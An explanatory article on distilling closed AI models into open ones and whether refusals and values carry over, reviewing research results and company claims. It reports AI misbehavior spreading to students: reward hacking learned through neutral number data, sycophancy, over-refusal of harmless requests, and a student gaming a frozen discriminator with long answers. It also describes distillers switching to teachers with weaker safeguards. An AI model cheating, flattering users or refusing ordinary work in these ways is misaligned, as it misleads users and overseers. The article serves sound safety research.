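# How safety behaviors pass from closed AI models to open ones through distillation

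## What is distillation from a closed model?

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Its original purpose was to save money, since large models are slow and expensive to run, and a small model that has learned to imitate a large one can often do much of the same work for less. AI companies routinely distill their own models for this reason. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

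Distillation also works when the teacher and student belong to different companies, and developers of freely downloadable models often distill from a rival's model. This is called unauthorized distillation if the teacher's provider has forbidden it. The student may pick up some of the teacher's abilities, and perhaps also some of its behavior, such as when it refuses, how it expresses doubt, and what it treats as harmful.

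### Weights, APIs and two kinds of training

A language model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called weights. Given some text, the model uses its weights to calculate how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of one. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Claude, GPT and Gemini are closed models, which means their makers keep the weights on servers they control. Customers' software reaches a closed model through an application programming interface (API). Each request a customer sends, together with the model's response, is one exchange.

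Distillation trains the student on the teacher's outputs, without using the teacher's weights. It cannot copy a model wholesale, as Toner told the senators, though it can speed up or replace some phases of building the student. Copying the weights would reproduce every behavior trained into the teacher, but distillation transfers only what the student learns from the outputs, so it is an open question which of the teacher's behaviors the student acquires.

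Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it language and general knowledge. They then use two methods to shape how it acts. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests with finished answers and adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that score highly more probable. The score, or reward, can come from a person, a program that checks a mathematical result, or another model. Alignment behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests or admitting uncertainty, come largely from these two methods.

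*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares two ways of training a model to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach. You get feedback on your own moves, but only once per game, and it doesn't tell you which move lost. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions a novice rarely reaches.

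### The loss of 2015

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana. They noticed that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers carry information. A good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. The ratio reflects what the network has learned about how things resemble each other, which the label "BMW" alone doesn't include.

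Such small probabilities barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a parameter called temperature, τ. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Dividing the scores by a τ above 1 before exponentiating makes the probabilities more even. For example, with invented scores of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot, the probabilities at τ = 1 are about 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At τ = 4 they are about 77%, 17% and 6%, so the two smaller ones have more effect on the student's training.

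With p_T for the teacher's probabilities, p_S for the student's and y for the correct label, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

L = α · [−log p_S(y)] + (1 − α) · τ² · KL(p_T^τ ‖ p_S^τ)

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives the correct label a low probability. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(k) · log [p(k) / q(k)], summed over all classes k,

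which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they part. The superscript τ marks probabilities computed at the raised temperature. The factor τ² is there because the second term's pull on the weights shrinks roughly as 1/τ², and without it every change of temperature would upset the balance between the terms. The weight α sets that balance, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with considerably less weight on the labels than on the teacher. They wrote the second term as a cross-entropy too. The two versions differ only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, as Song and Zheng show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), so they train the same student.

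Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the training images of the small network, the student. After they corrected a single number in the student that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could only have learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network, the teacher, gave to "3" on images of other digits.

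### Learning from text alone

For a language model the classes are the possible next tokens, and someone who holds the teacher's weights can apply the 2015 loss at every position in a text. An outsider who sees only finished responses cannot. The form that works for outsiders goes back to Kim and Rush, in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), who wanted to shrink translation systems. It treats the whole response as the thing to imitate:

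L = average of −log p_S(y | x), over responses y sampled from the teacher for request x

In practice, the outsider sends the teacher many requests, stores the responses and trains the student to make each one more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning on examples the teacher wrote. Kim and Rush mostly used one high-scoring translation per sentence instead of random samples. Their student roughly matched a much larger teacher and translated ten times faster, even though one translation seems to capture little of what the teacher might have written. A single output from the simplest search accounted for, on average, between 1.3% and 2.3% of the teacher's total probability.

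Averaged over unlimited samples, the text-only loss is smallest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's, just like the loss that uses full probabilities. But an outsider gets less information per token, one sampled token instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and needs more text to compensate. Adding more text has diminishing returns. Thinking Machines fine-tuned a small open model on a larger one's worked solutions to 400,000 problems and reached 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It estimated by extrapolation that reaching 70% would take about two million problems.

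In 2023, developers began using this method to build chatbots. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. Vicuna's developers used ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classes both as plain fine-tuning on a teacher's responses, and *SODA* (2026) describes that approach as the standard baseline for learning from a closed model.

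Alpaca and Vicuna were attempts to get an open model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Two projects from later in 2023 used stronger models to align open ones, so distillation has sometimes been intended to pass on a closed model's values. UltraFeedback is a dataset in which GPT-4 scored many models' answers for qualities that include truthfulness and honesty. Hugging Face built Zephyr from an open model by the French developer Mistral. It fine-tuned that model on dialogues from a stronger model, then trained it to favor the answers that GPT-4 had scored higher.

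### When the teacher scores the student's own text

When a student model trained only on its teacher's outputs makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, which leads to further mistakes. Song and Zheng explain that, in the worst case, the accumulated error grows with the square of the text's length.

On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write and having the teacher score what it wrote, token by token. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model's current way of acting.) In the version Thinking Machines describes, the reward for each token is

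log p_T(token | text so far) − log p_S(token | text so far)

Training penalizes a token if the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the student does, and reinforces it if the teacher assigns it a higher one. The average penalty over text the student generates equals KL(p_S ‖ p_T), which is the 2015 divergence with teacher and student swapped. In one example, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The words where its reasoning went wrong received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost none because it was predictable from that reasoning.

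*Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) traces on-policy distillation for language models back to at least 2020, when Lin and colleagues had a teacher model continue text that the student had begun. The method is effective and takes relatively little computation. Thinking Machines reproduces figures from the Chinese developer Qwen for a small model that initially scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

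Both of those projects had access to the teacher's probabilities, which customers of a closed model generally lack. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token of the student's text, and closed APIs mostly withhold such numbers. Claude's API has a mode that accepts software written for OpenAI's, but the log-probabilities field in that mode is always empty, according to Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK 相容性* ("OpenAI SDK compatibility"). In 2025 Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed log-probabilities among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support. A developer reported in a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that those models do return some log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but these are for text the model has just written, not for the student's text. Teacher and student may also split text into different tokens,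 in which case their probabilities can't be matched token by token.

Researchers are getting better at distilling from closed teachers whose token probabilities they can't read. Chi and colleagues, at Microsoft, trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers from the student's. They used its score as the student's reward and kept retraining it as the student improved. When they froze the discriminator instead, the student learned within about 300 steps to get high scores from it by writing very long answers. Their best student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 52.1 with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 50.6 for plain fine-tuning on the same teacher's text and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat itself. The student scored 50.0 before any distillation, so the test barely separated the models, and matching GPT-5-Chat on it is a modest achievement. *EvoOPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues,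 2026) instead asks the closed teacher for written feedback and shows it to a model whose probabilities can be read. That model, which now has more information than the student, scores the student's output token by token.

### What outsiders take

Developers collect four kinds of output from closed models: answers, reasoning traces, grades and new tasks. All four appear in Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which the company accuses three Chinese developers of unauthorized distillation. Anthropic has an interest in that dispute, but the categories match the methods in the research literature.

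Answers are the simplest kind of output to use. They give the student examples of content, format and tone, and of refusals wherever the teacher refused. Their weakness is that students copy style more easily than competence. Thinking Machines cites *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) for the finding that students can take on a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

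A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. It shows the student which steps to try, when to check its work, and when to give up on an approach. A trace about a risky request might also include the teacher's reasons for refusing, which a one-line refusal omits. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a reasoning model, R1, whose traces anyone can read. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 69.7% on the AIME 2024 math exam after training on 800,000 of R1's outputs.

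Closed providers restrict access to their models' reasoning traces. In September 2024, OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, and cited competitive advantage as one reason. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other models trained on that reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers can still get at most a summary. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes the same policy for Claude and adds that some models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

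A developer can have the closed model grade the student's answers, perhaps against a list of criteria, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. This requires only an ordinary text API. A grade carries far less information than an answer from the closed model, but it applies to the student's own work. The student learns which answers the closed model judges to be better or worse. The grades can also teach the student about honesty or harm if the criteria cover them, but grades based only on whether code runs teach it nothing about refusing.

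The teacher can also generate new tasks for the student to practice on. Anthropic describes distillers generating tens of thousands of them for reinforcement learning, in which the student finds its own solutions by trial and reward. Good tasks can greatly improve the student's ability, especially in programming, where a test can check the result, but they contain no examples of the teacher refusing a request. Two students of the same closed model may therefore pick up quite different amounts of its behavior, depending on which outputs their developers collected.

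### Two levels of safeguard

Closed models have two kinds of safeguards, and distillation affects them very differently. Model-level safeguards are tendencies trained into the weights, such as refusing harmful requests. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include filters on requests, checks on who holds the account, and monitoring for patterns of misuse.

Suppose someone uses a closed model's API to ask how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. An input classifier, a separate program that estimates how dangerous a request is, checks it first. The wording is vague, so the estimate stays below the threshold and the request reaches the model. The model refuses because its training has made refusal the likely response when an answer could be used to cause such harm. Here the refusal, a model-level safeguard, stopped a request that the classifier, a system-level safeguard,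 had missed. In another case, the classifier may stop a request that the model would have answered.

Suppose the person asking was a developer collecting training data. A student model can learn from the refusal, provided the developer asked such questions and kept the refusals in the dataset. If the classifier had blocked the request, the developer would have received only an error message or a stock notice, and no amount of training on those would reproduce the classifier. Once the student's weights are public, whoever runs the model decides whether to add a filter, and can also try to train the refusals away.

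People often confuse system-level and model-level safeguards in public arguments. In a post, Anthropic warns that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that American companies build against uses such as bioweapons development. This is true almost by definition for system-level safeguards. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's help page on its defenses against distillation, lists classifiers and account restrictions, which could not be part of a student model's weights. For model-level safeguards, the warning is a prediction about what students learn, and the post includes no measurements to support it.

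## Does a student inherit its teacher's refusals and values?

A student trained only on its teacher's answers to coding tasks gets no direct training in how to respond when asked how to make a poison.

A student's answers to harmful requests can change even when its training data contains no such requests, because the same weights produce all of its answers. Developers often start from an open model that already refuses some requests, and even harmless training can weaken those refusals. Shang, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) using SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model. After safety training, it gave unsafe answers to 2.58% of harmful requests, averaged over four tests. After one pass of fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, the figure rose to 14.16%. A larger model, Llama-3.2-3B, went from 0.55% to 18.74%. Shang and colleagues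 think safety training is easy to undo because it uses little data compared with pretraining and changes the weights only modestly.

Distillation can therefore add refusals from the teacher while eroding those the student already had. A safety test of the finished student measures only the net result.

### When the teacher's refusals are in the data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to copy only the refusals of a closed model, OpenAI's o1-mini. They sent it 28,190 prompts from XSafety, a set of risky requests in ten languages, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B on its answers. Before this training, all three models could already follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a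 small set of added ones, in this case about 0.5% of the total.

The test was MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages, six of which did not appear in the training data. GPT-4o labeled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid, where "invalid" meant garbled or irrelevant. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts. All three students scored worse after training on its answers than before:

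| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all of o1-mini's answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. Gemma and Qwen again gave more unsafe answers, averaging 19.7% and 8.6%. Llama's increase was indistinguishable from chance, but it gave significantly fewer safe answers and more invalid ones. Unsafe answers also rose in larger models, by 8.4 percentage points in Llama-2-13B, 6.8 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 in Qwen3-14B, so small size doesn't explain the result. LoRA doesn't explain it either, since Gemma-2-2B still gave 19.8% unsafe answers when they trained all of its weights.

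Zhang and colleagues suggest three causes that compound one another. One is that many of o1-mini's answers weren't plain refusals. Another model classed 57.2% of the answers as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" examples, which are harmless but close to harmful. These included careful accounts of controversial history and role-play that o1-mini had kept safe. Because such examples pair a risky-looking request with help, a student trained on them may learn to help without learning where o1-mini would have stopped.

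They also suspect that students amplify the teacher's occasional lapses, as earlier research found for gender bias. The last suggested cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases things the model had learned before. The students' math scores also fell; Llama's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 70.4% to 62.6%.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment only for the boundary explanation. When they trained the students on the simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they had started, and Gemma's decline shrank by more than half. The filtered dataset was also smaller, so some of the improvement could come from training less. Math scores stayed down, which fits with forgetting. MultiJail contains only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether the students had also begun to refuse harmless ones.

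Students can evidently learn refusals from a closed model's text, but the developer has to filter the text first. A developer who trains on all of a closed model's answers to dangerous questions may get a less safe model than the one they started with.

### Teachers whose probabilities are visible

Zhang and colleagues had only o1-mini's finished text. Shang and colleagues, who could read their teacher's token probabilities, had more success. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, an open model whose developers had built safety into pretraining by rewriting risky web pages as safe explanations, refusal dialogues and educational articles. The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, its conventionally pretrained counterpart.

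The student learned through on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text, and also trained on ordinary instruction and safety examples. Every model was then fine-tuned on GSM8K to test whether its safety would last. The student's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.16% to 5.16%, while the same model given safety training without a teacher reached 14.16%. The safety-pretrained model itself, after the same safety training, reached only 0.80%.

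Shang and colleagues also trained a student on text that SafeLM had written. Before the math fine-tuning, this student seemed just as safe, with 0.31% of its answers unsafe. Afterward, 15.47% were unsafe, slightly worse than with no teacher. Their explanation is that SafeLM's text rarely becomes harmful, so a student trained on it never learns to recover once it has begun a harmful answer. In on-policy training, the student does begin such answers, and the teacher's probabilities teach it to recover.

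That second student is closer to what an outsider could train from a closed model, although it still had access to the teacher's full probabilities, which an outsider would lack. If the result generalizes, a student that learned refusals from a closed model's text could pass a safety test on release day, but those refusals could fade as soon as someone fine-tuned it for another purpose. However, the evidence comes from a single small teacher.

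Access to a teacher's probabilities isn't enough by itself for a student to inherit its safety behavior. When Shang and colleagues used on-policy distillation with a teacher that had received safety training only after pretraining, the student ended at 15.82%. Zhang and colleagues cite an anonymous manuscript in which distilling from probabilities damaged safety more than distilling from text did.

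The benefit is also smaller outside the best case. Among students from the Llama family, which split text into different tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers 11.57% of the time after the math fine-tuning with on-policy distillation, and 18.74% without a teacher. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 11.86% and 16.66%. In a harsher test, Shang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data. The distilled SmolLM2 kept a small safety advantage when these made up 10% of the data, but lost it at 20%.

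In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) train a model to imitate a modified copy of itself instead of an outside teacher. They run the model on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and compare its internal activations. The difference gives a "refusal direction", and adding it to the activations produces the teacher, a copy of the model that refuses nearly everything. They then find the 50 tokens whose probabilities this change raises most consistently, and train the original model on-policy to match the teacher on those tokens alone, which is meant to leave its other abilities intact.

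SafeSteer needs only 100 harmful prompts for its training step. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 4.59% to 1.48%, averaged over seven tests, while the model's general ability stayed about the same. Llama-3-8B's rate barely changed, going from 3.75% to 3.54%. SafeSteer's teacher is a modified copy of the student, so these results aren't evidence that refusals pass between different companies' models. They suggest that a developer who has distilled only skills from a closed model could strengthen the student's refusals afterward with little training data.

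### When the data show only skills

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic says that unauthorized distillation generally targets coding, data analysis, reasoning and tool use, and that Claude's robust safeguards "do not transfer when our models are distilled by an unauthorized lab." This is firmer than its wording in February, when it called distilled models "unlikely to retain" safeguards. The summary of Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) is softer than the September statement. It describes developers copying capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards", which allows for some safeguards in the copy.

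The September statement is true of system-level safeguards, which no student can copy. Whether it is also true of model-level safeguards depends on what happens to a student's refusals when its training data includes no refusals.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, ran an experiment close to this. The teacher was Qwen3-32B, an open model, and the students were three smaller models, two from other developers. They collected the teacher's worked answers to science and other technical questions and kept only the correct ones, so the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then tested the students on SORRY-Bench and ManagerBench. SORRY-Bench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. In ManagerBench, the model manages an operation and must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people.

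| Model | Complied with harmful requests, before and after | Avoided harm to people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 49% | 35% → 46% |
| Ministral-8B | 68% → 58% | 14% → 25% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33% → 25% | 24% → 45% |
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 29% | 51% |

Refusals strengthened in two students and weakened in the third, which was, oddly, the one most closely related to the teacher. These results are inconsistent with refusals always transferring or never transferring.

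Harm avoidance rose in all three students, toward the teacher's level. To check whether the teacher was responsible, Tang and Yen made two altered copies of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept risks to people and one more careful about them. Both copies' students trained on correct answers to the same questions. Students of the risk-accepting copy then avoided harm in 19% to 31% of scenarios, and students of the careful copy did so in 34% to 59%. The effect was weaker with a teacher from the Mistral family, and the two versions of Granite barely differed. The altered teachers made no consistent difference on refusal tests.

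A student may partly learn how its teacher weighs harm against other goals without learning its refusals. Some of the change may just be general caution, because Granite also became less willing to take the practical option when only property was at risk. After training on the unaltered teacher's answers, it chose that option 86% of the time instead of 95%.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 provides a test with models that people use. DeepSeek released six Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 of R1's outputs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1 had a stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward based on 106,000 labeled prompts, and that no such training is documented for the students. The outside tests don't establish how many of the 800,000 outputs were refusals, so this case is harder to interpret than Tang and Yen's.

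*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest student with Llama 3.3, the safety-trained model it was built from. The student gave safe responses less often on all four safety tests. Its rate was 46.0% against Llama 3.3's 52.9% on a broad set of policy violations, 22.3% against 27.1% on requests for help with cyberattacks, and 43.2% against 70.4% on misuse of a code interpreter. In simulated phishing conversations, Llama 3.3 responded safely 4% of the time and the student never did.

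R1 scored 51.6% on the policy test and 49.6% on the code test, so the student was less safe on both tests than either its starting model or its teacher. Imitating R1 more closely would have made it safer on both. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning damaged refusals Llama 3.3 already had. However, the student did 11 points better than Llama 3.3 on hateful and toxic content.

How reasoning models refuse may be part of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues observed that ordinary models usually refuse at once, whereas R1 and its students reason first and refuse only if they identify a danger while reasoning. Tang and Yen cite earlier research showing that refusals can depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer. A student trained to begin every answer with a reasoning trace may skip the point where its refusals used to start.

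Results in Chinese are more mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six students with instruction-trained Qwen and Llama models for the telecom company China Unicom. On multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content, four students did worse than their counterparts and two did better. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student had the largest drop, from 91.6% to 81.9%, while the 8-billion Llama student rose from 69.2% to 76.5%. The results looked better on questions the models should refuse. Four students gave harmful answers less often than their counterparts, and in the other two the rate rose from zero to about 1%.

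For two of the students, these comparisons don't measure what distillation removed. The China Unicom team compared them with the instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* lists their starting points as the plain versions, which lack the instruction training that developers normally add.

The Llama student refused 59.4% of the risky questions, compared with 60.7% for the instruction-trained Llama, and gave slightly fewer harmful answers. It had no documented safety training of its own, so it probably learned much of this behavior from R1's outputs, though pretraining may have contributed.

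A company can apparently pass on refusals quite well when it distills its own models. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Qwen3-8B's developer distilled it from a much larger Qwen model instead of using reinforcement learning. The unmodified model gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the MultiJail prompts, less than half the rate of Llama-3-8B. Nobody has isolated where its refusals came from, but distillation didn't prevent them.

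Anthropic's statement is therefore too broad as a claim about model-level safeguards. Training on skills alone can weaken a student's refusals, sometimes severely, but it can also strengthen them. None of these experiments used Claude as the teacher. Anthropic could train an open model on Claude's coding and reasoning outputs and measure its refusals before and after, but its September report doesn't include this measurement. Government evaluations of Chinese companies' released models don't answer the question because they can't separate the effects of distillation from those of the rest of the companies' training.

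Developers can also repair weakened refusals, but the result depends on the method. After distillation, Tang and Yen's Qwen2.5-7B complied with 21% of the requests in HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one of two answers, cut this to 7%. Supervised fine-tuning on prompts from the same safety dataset raised it to 60%, even worse than the result Zhang and Liu's team got from o1-mini's answers. Supervised fine-tuning did work for Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom, who trained R1 and its students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety with reasoning. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18 points with no significant loss of reasoning ability.

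### Dangerous skills from harmless exchanges

Anthropic also says in its September report that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects." Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning improves performance at nearly every task, so a student that learns to reason better on harmless problems will also reason better on harmful ones.

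The report describes no experiment, gives no figures and cites no supporting paper. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) partly supports Anthropic's claim by describing how harmless-looking scientific outputs from a frontier model can make an open model more capable of harmful work. Its finding is narrower than Anthropic's claim because the outputs came from a scientific domain relevant to the harm, and it concerns ability, not whether refusals transfer.

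Tang and Yen trained student models on science and technical questions, yet Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on other subjects rose from 38.5% to 55.3%. This gain was about as large as its gain on new questions in the subjects it had studied. But none of the students improved significantly on GPQA, a test of very difficult science questions. Distillation made them better at ordinary exam questions in many fields, but this doesn't show that they gained the expertise that dangerous work would require.

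A student that refuses as often as it did before distillation can still be more dangerous if greater capability makes its unsafe answers better. Zhou and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 with its R1-trained version on policy questions that both answered unsafely, and found that the distilled model's answers were generally more helpful to the person asking. Its phishing attempts were also somewhat more skillful, scoring 1.96 out of 5 compared with 1.61.

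### Faults that come with the text

Students can inherit a teacher's faults as well as its safeguards. The easiest fault to look for is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues used 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, and found that R1's largest student flatly refused 4.4% of them, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.3 and 3.2% for R1. When asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, the student replied that it had no access to internal company information. The student refused only five more prompts than Llama 3.3, too few to establish that it learned over-refusal from R1. It also complied with harmful requests more often, so it doesn't seem to have become more or less cautious overall, but it may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

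*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* reported in 2023 that student models make confident errors. This happens because training on a teacher's plain statement of a fact makes that statement more probable, whether or not the student has the knowledge behind it. On a new question, the student may have learned the tone but not the fact. Tang and Yen's results are more encouraging about ability, since their students improved on questions they hadn't seen. But their tests mark answers only as right or wrong, so they don't measure whether a student can recognize when it's guessing.

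Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, can also pass to students. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied students trained to prefer one teacher's answers to another's. The student's sycophancy correlated with the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred teacher's sycophancy rate to the other's. For example, if the preferred teacher gave in to users 30% of the time and the other 10%, the student would tend to become more sycophantic than if both gave in 30% of the time. Developers could use closed models as teachers, since this kind of training needs only their finished answers. A developer who chose the preferred teacher for its skill could make the student more sycophantic without noticing.

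Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, such as by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If a teacher's solutions contain such tricks, a student trained to imitate them should learn the tricks too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students learned to cheat even from data that contained no cheating. After training on number sequences from a reward-hacking teacher, they cheated in 58.3% of test episodes, compared with at most 10.9% for the control models. However, the teacher and students shared a base model, which Anthropic's alignment blog had reported was necessary for such transfer.

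A student can also inherit its teacher's name. Training treats the answer to "Who made you?" like any other response, so a student may call itself Claude or ChatGPT if the collected text does. This fault is easy to notice and usually harmless, though people sometimes treat it as proof of where a model's training data came from.

### Developers choose what to copy

Developers can also ask a teacher for behavior it doesn't normally show and train a student on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive queries, including questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic inferred from the requests that DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics, but the requests alone don't establish what DeepSeek did with the answers.

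If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek's models would have learned to avoid political topics from text that Claude wrote at DeepSeek's request. Developers can also request output that serves safety, as when Zephyr's developers used GPT-4's judgments to align an open model. In both cases, the student's values come from the developer's requests as much as from the teacher.

Developers can also pick a teacher that refuses less. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu tried to distill cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time, but gave up because the safeguards interfered. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models' safeguards were weaker.

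## Can traits pass through data that do not show them?

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that deleting the training examples that show a teacher's unwanted behavior may not stop a student from acquiring it. They trained students only on lists of numbers, and the students still acquired the teacher's favorite animal. They called this subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from teacher to student through data that do not visibly express it.

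### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The teacher was an ordinary chat model. In its system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every request, the researchers told it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists without showing it the system prompt, and asked it 50 differently worded questions about the trait.

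Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Students of a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned them in up to 50.4%, depending on the other settings, when both training and testing used Qwen's default system prompt. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect with cats. One of their students named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time.

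The effect varies by model and by trait. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B they found it only for preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) extended the experiment to eight new kinds of training task and found some transfer in all of them. When the task was summarizing text, a preference for whales passed on almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did.

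Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behavior, according to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), but the transfer failed when the teacher and student started from different base models. For example, *Beyond Owls* reports that a love of owls did not pass between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

### Why a small step carries the trait

Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem to explain why shared starting weights matter. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a version of the argument that is only a few lines long.

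Write f(θ) for the list of a model's outputs on all the training inputs when its weights are θ. Teacher and student both start at θ₀. The teacher then acquires its trait through training that moves its weights by Δ. The Jacobian J is a table of slopes at θ₀, with one entry for each pair of an output and a weight, giving the rate at which that output changes with that weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs have changed by

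f(θ₀ + Δ) − f(θ₀) ≈ JΔ

The student tries to match the teacher's outputs under squared loss:

L(θ) = ½ ‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + Δ)‖²

At the starting point, the gradient of this loss is Jᵀ[f(θ₀) − f(θ₀ + Δ)], which is about −JᵀJΔ. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with learning rate η the student's first update is

δ = η JᵀJΔ

The inner product of the two updates is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. Here it is

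Δ · δ = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η ‖JΔ‖²

This is a sum of squares multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative, and the student's first step never points away from the teacher's. If Δ was a small gradient step that reduced some loss, such as the loss on questions about cats, then to first order the student's step can't increase that loss. The derivation doesn't depend on what the training inputs are about, so it also applies when they are lists of numbers.

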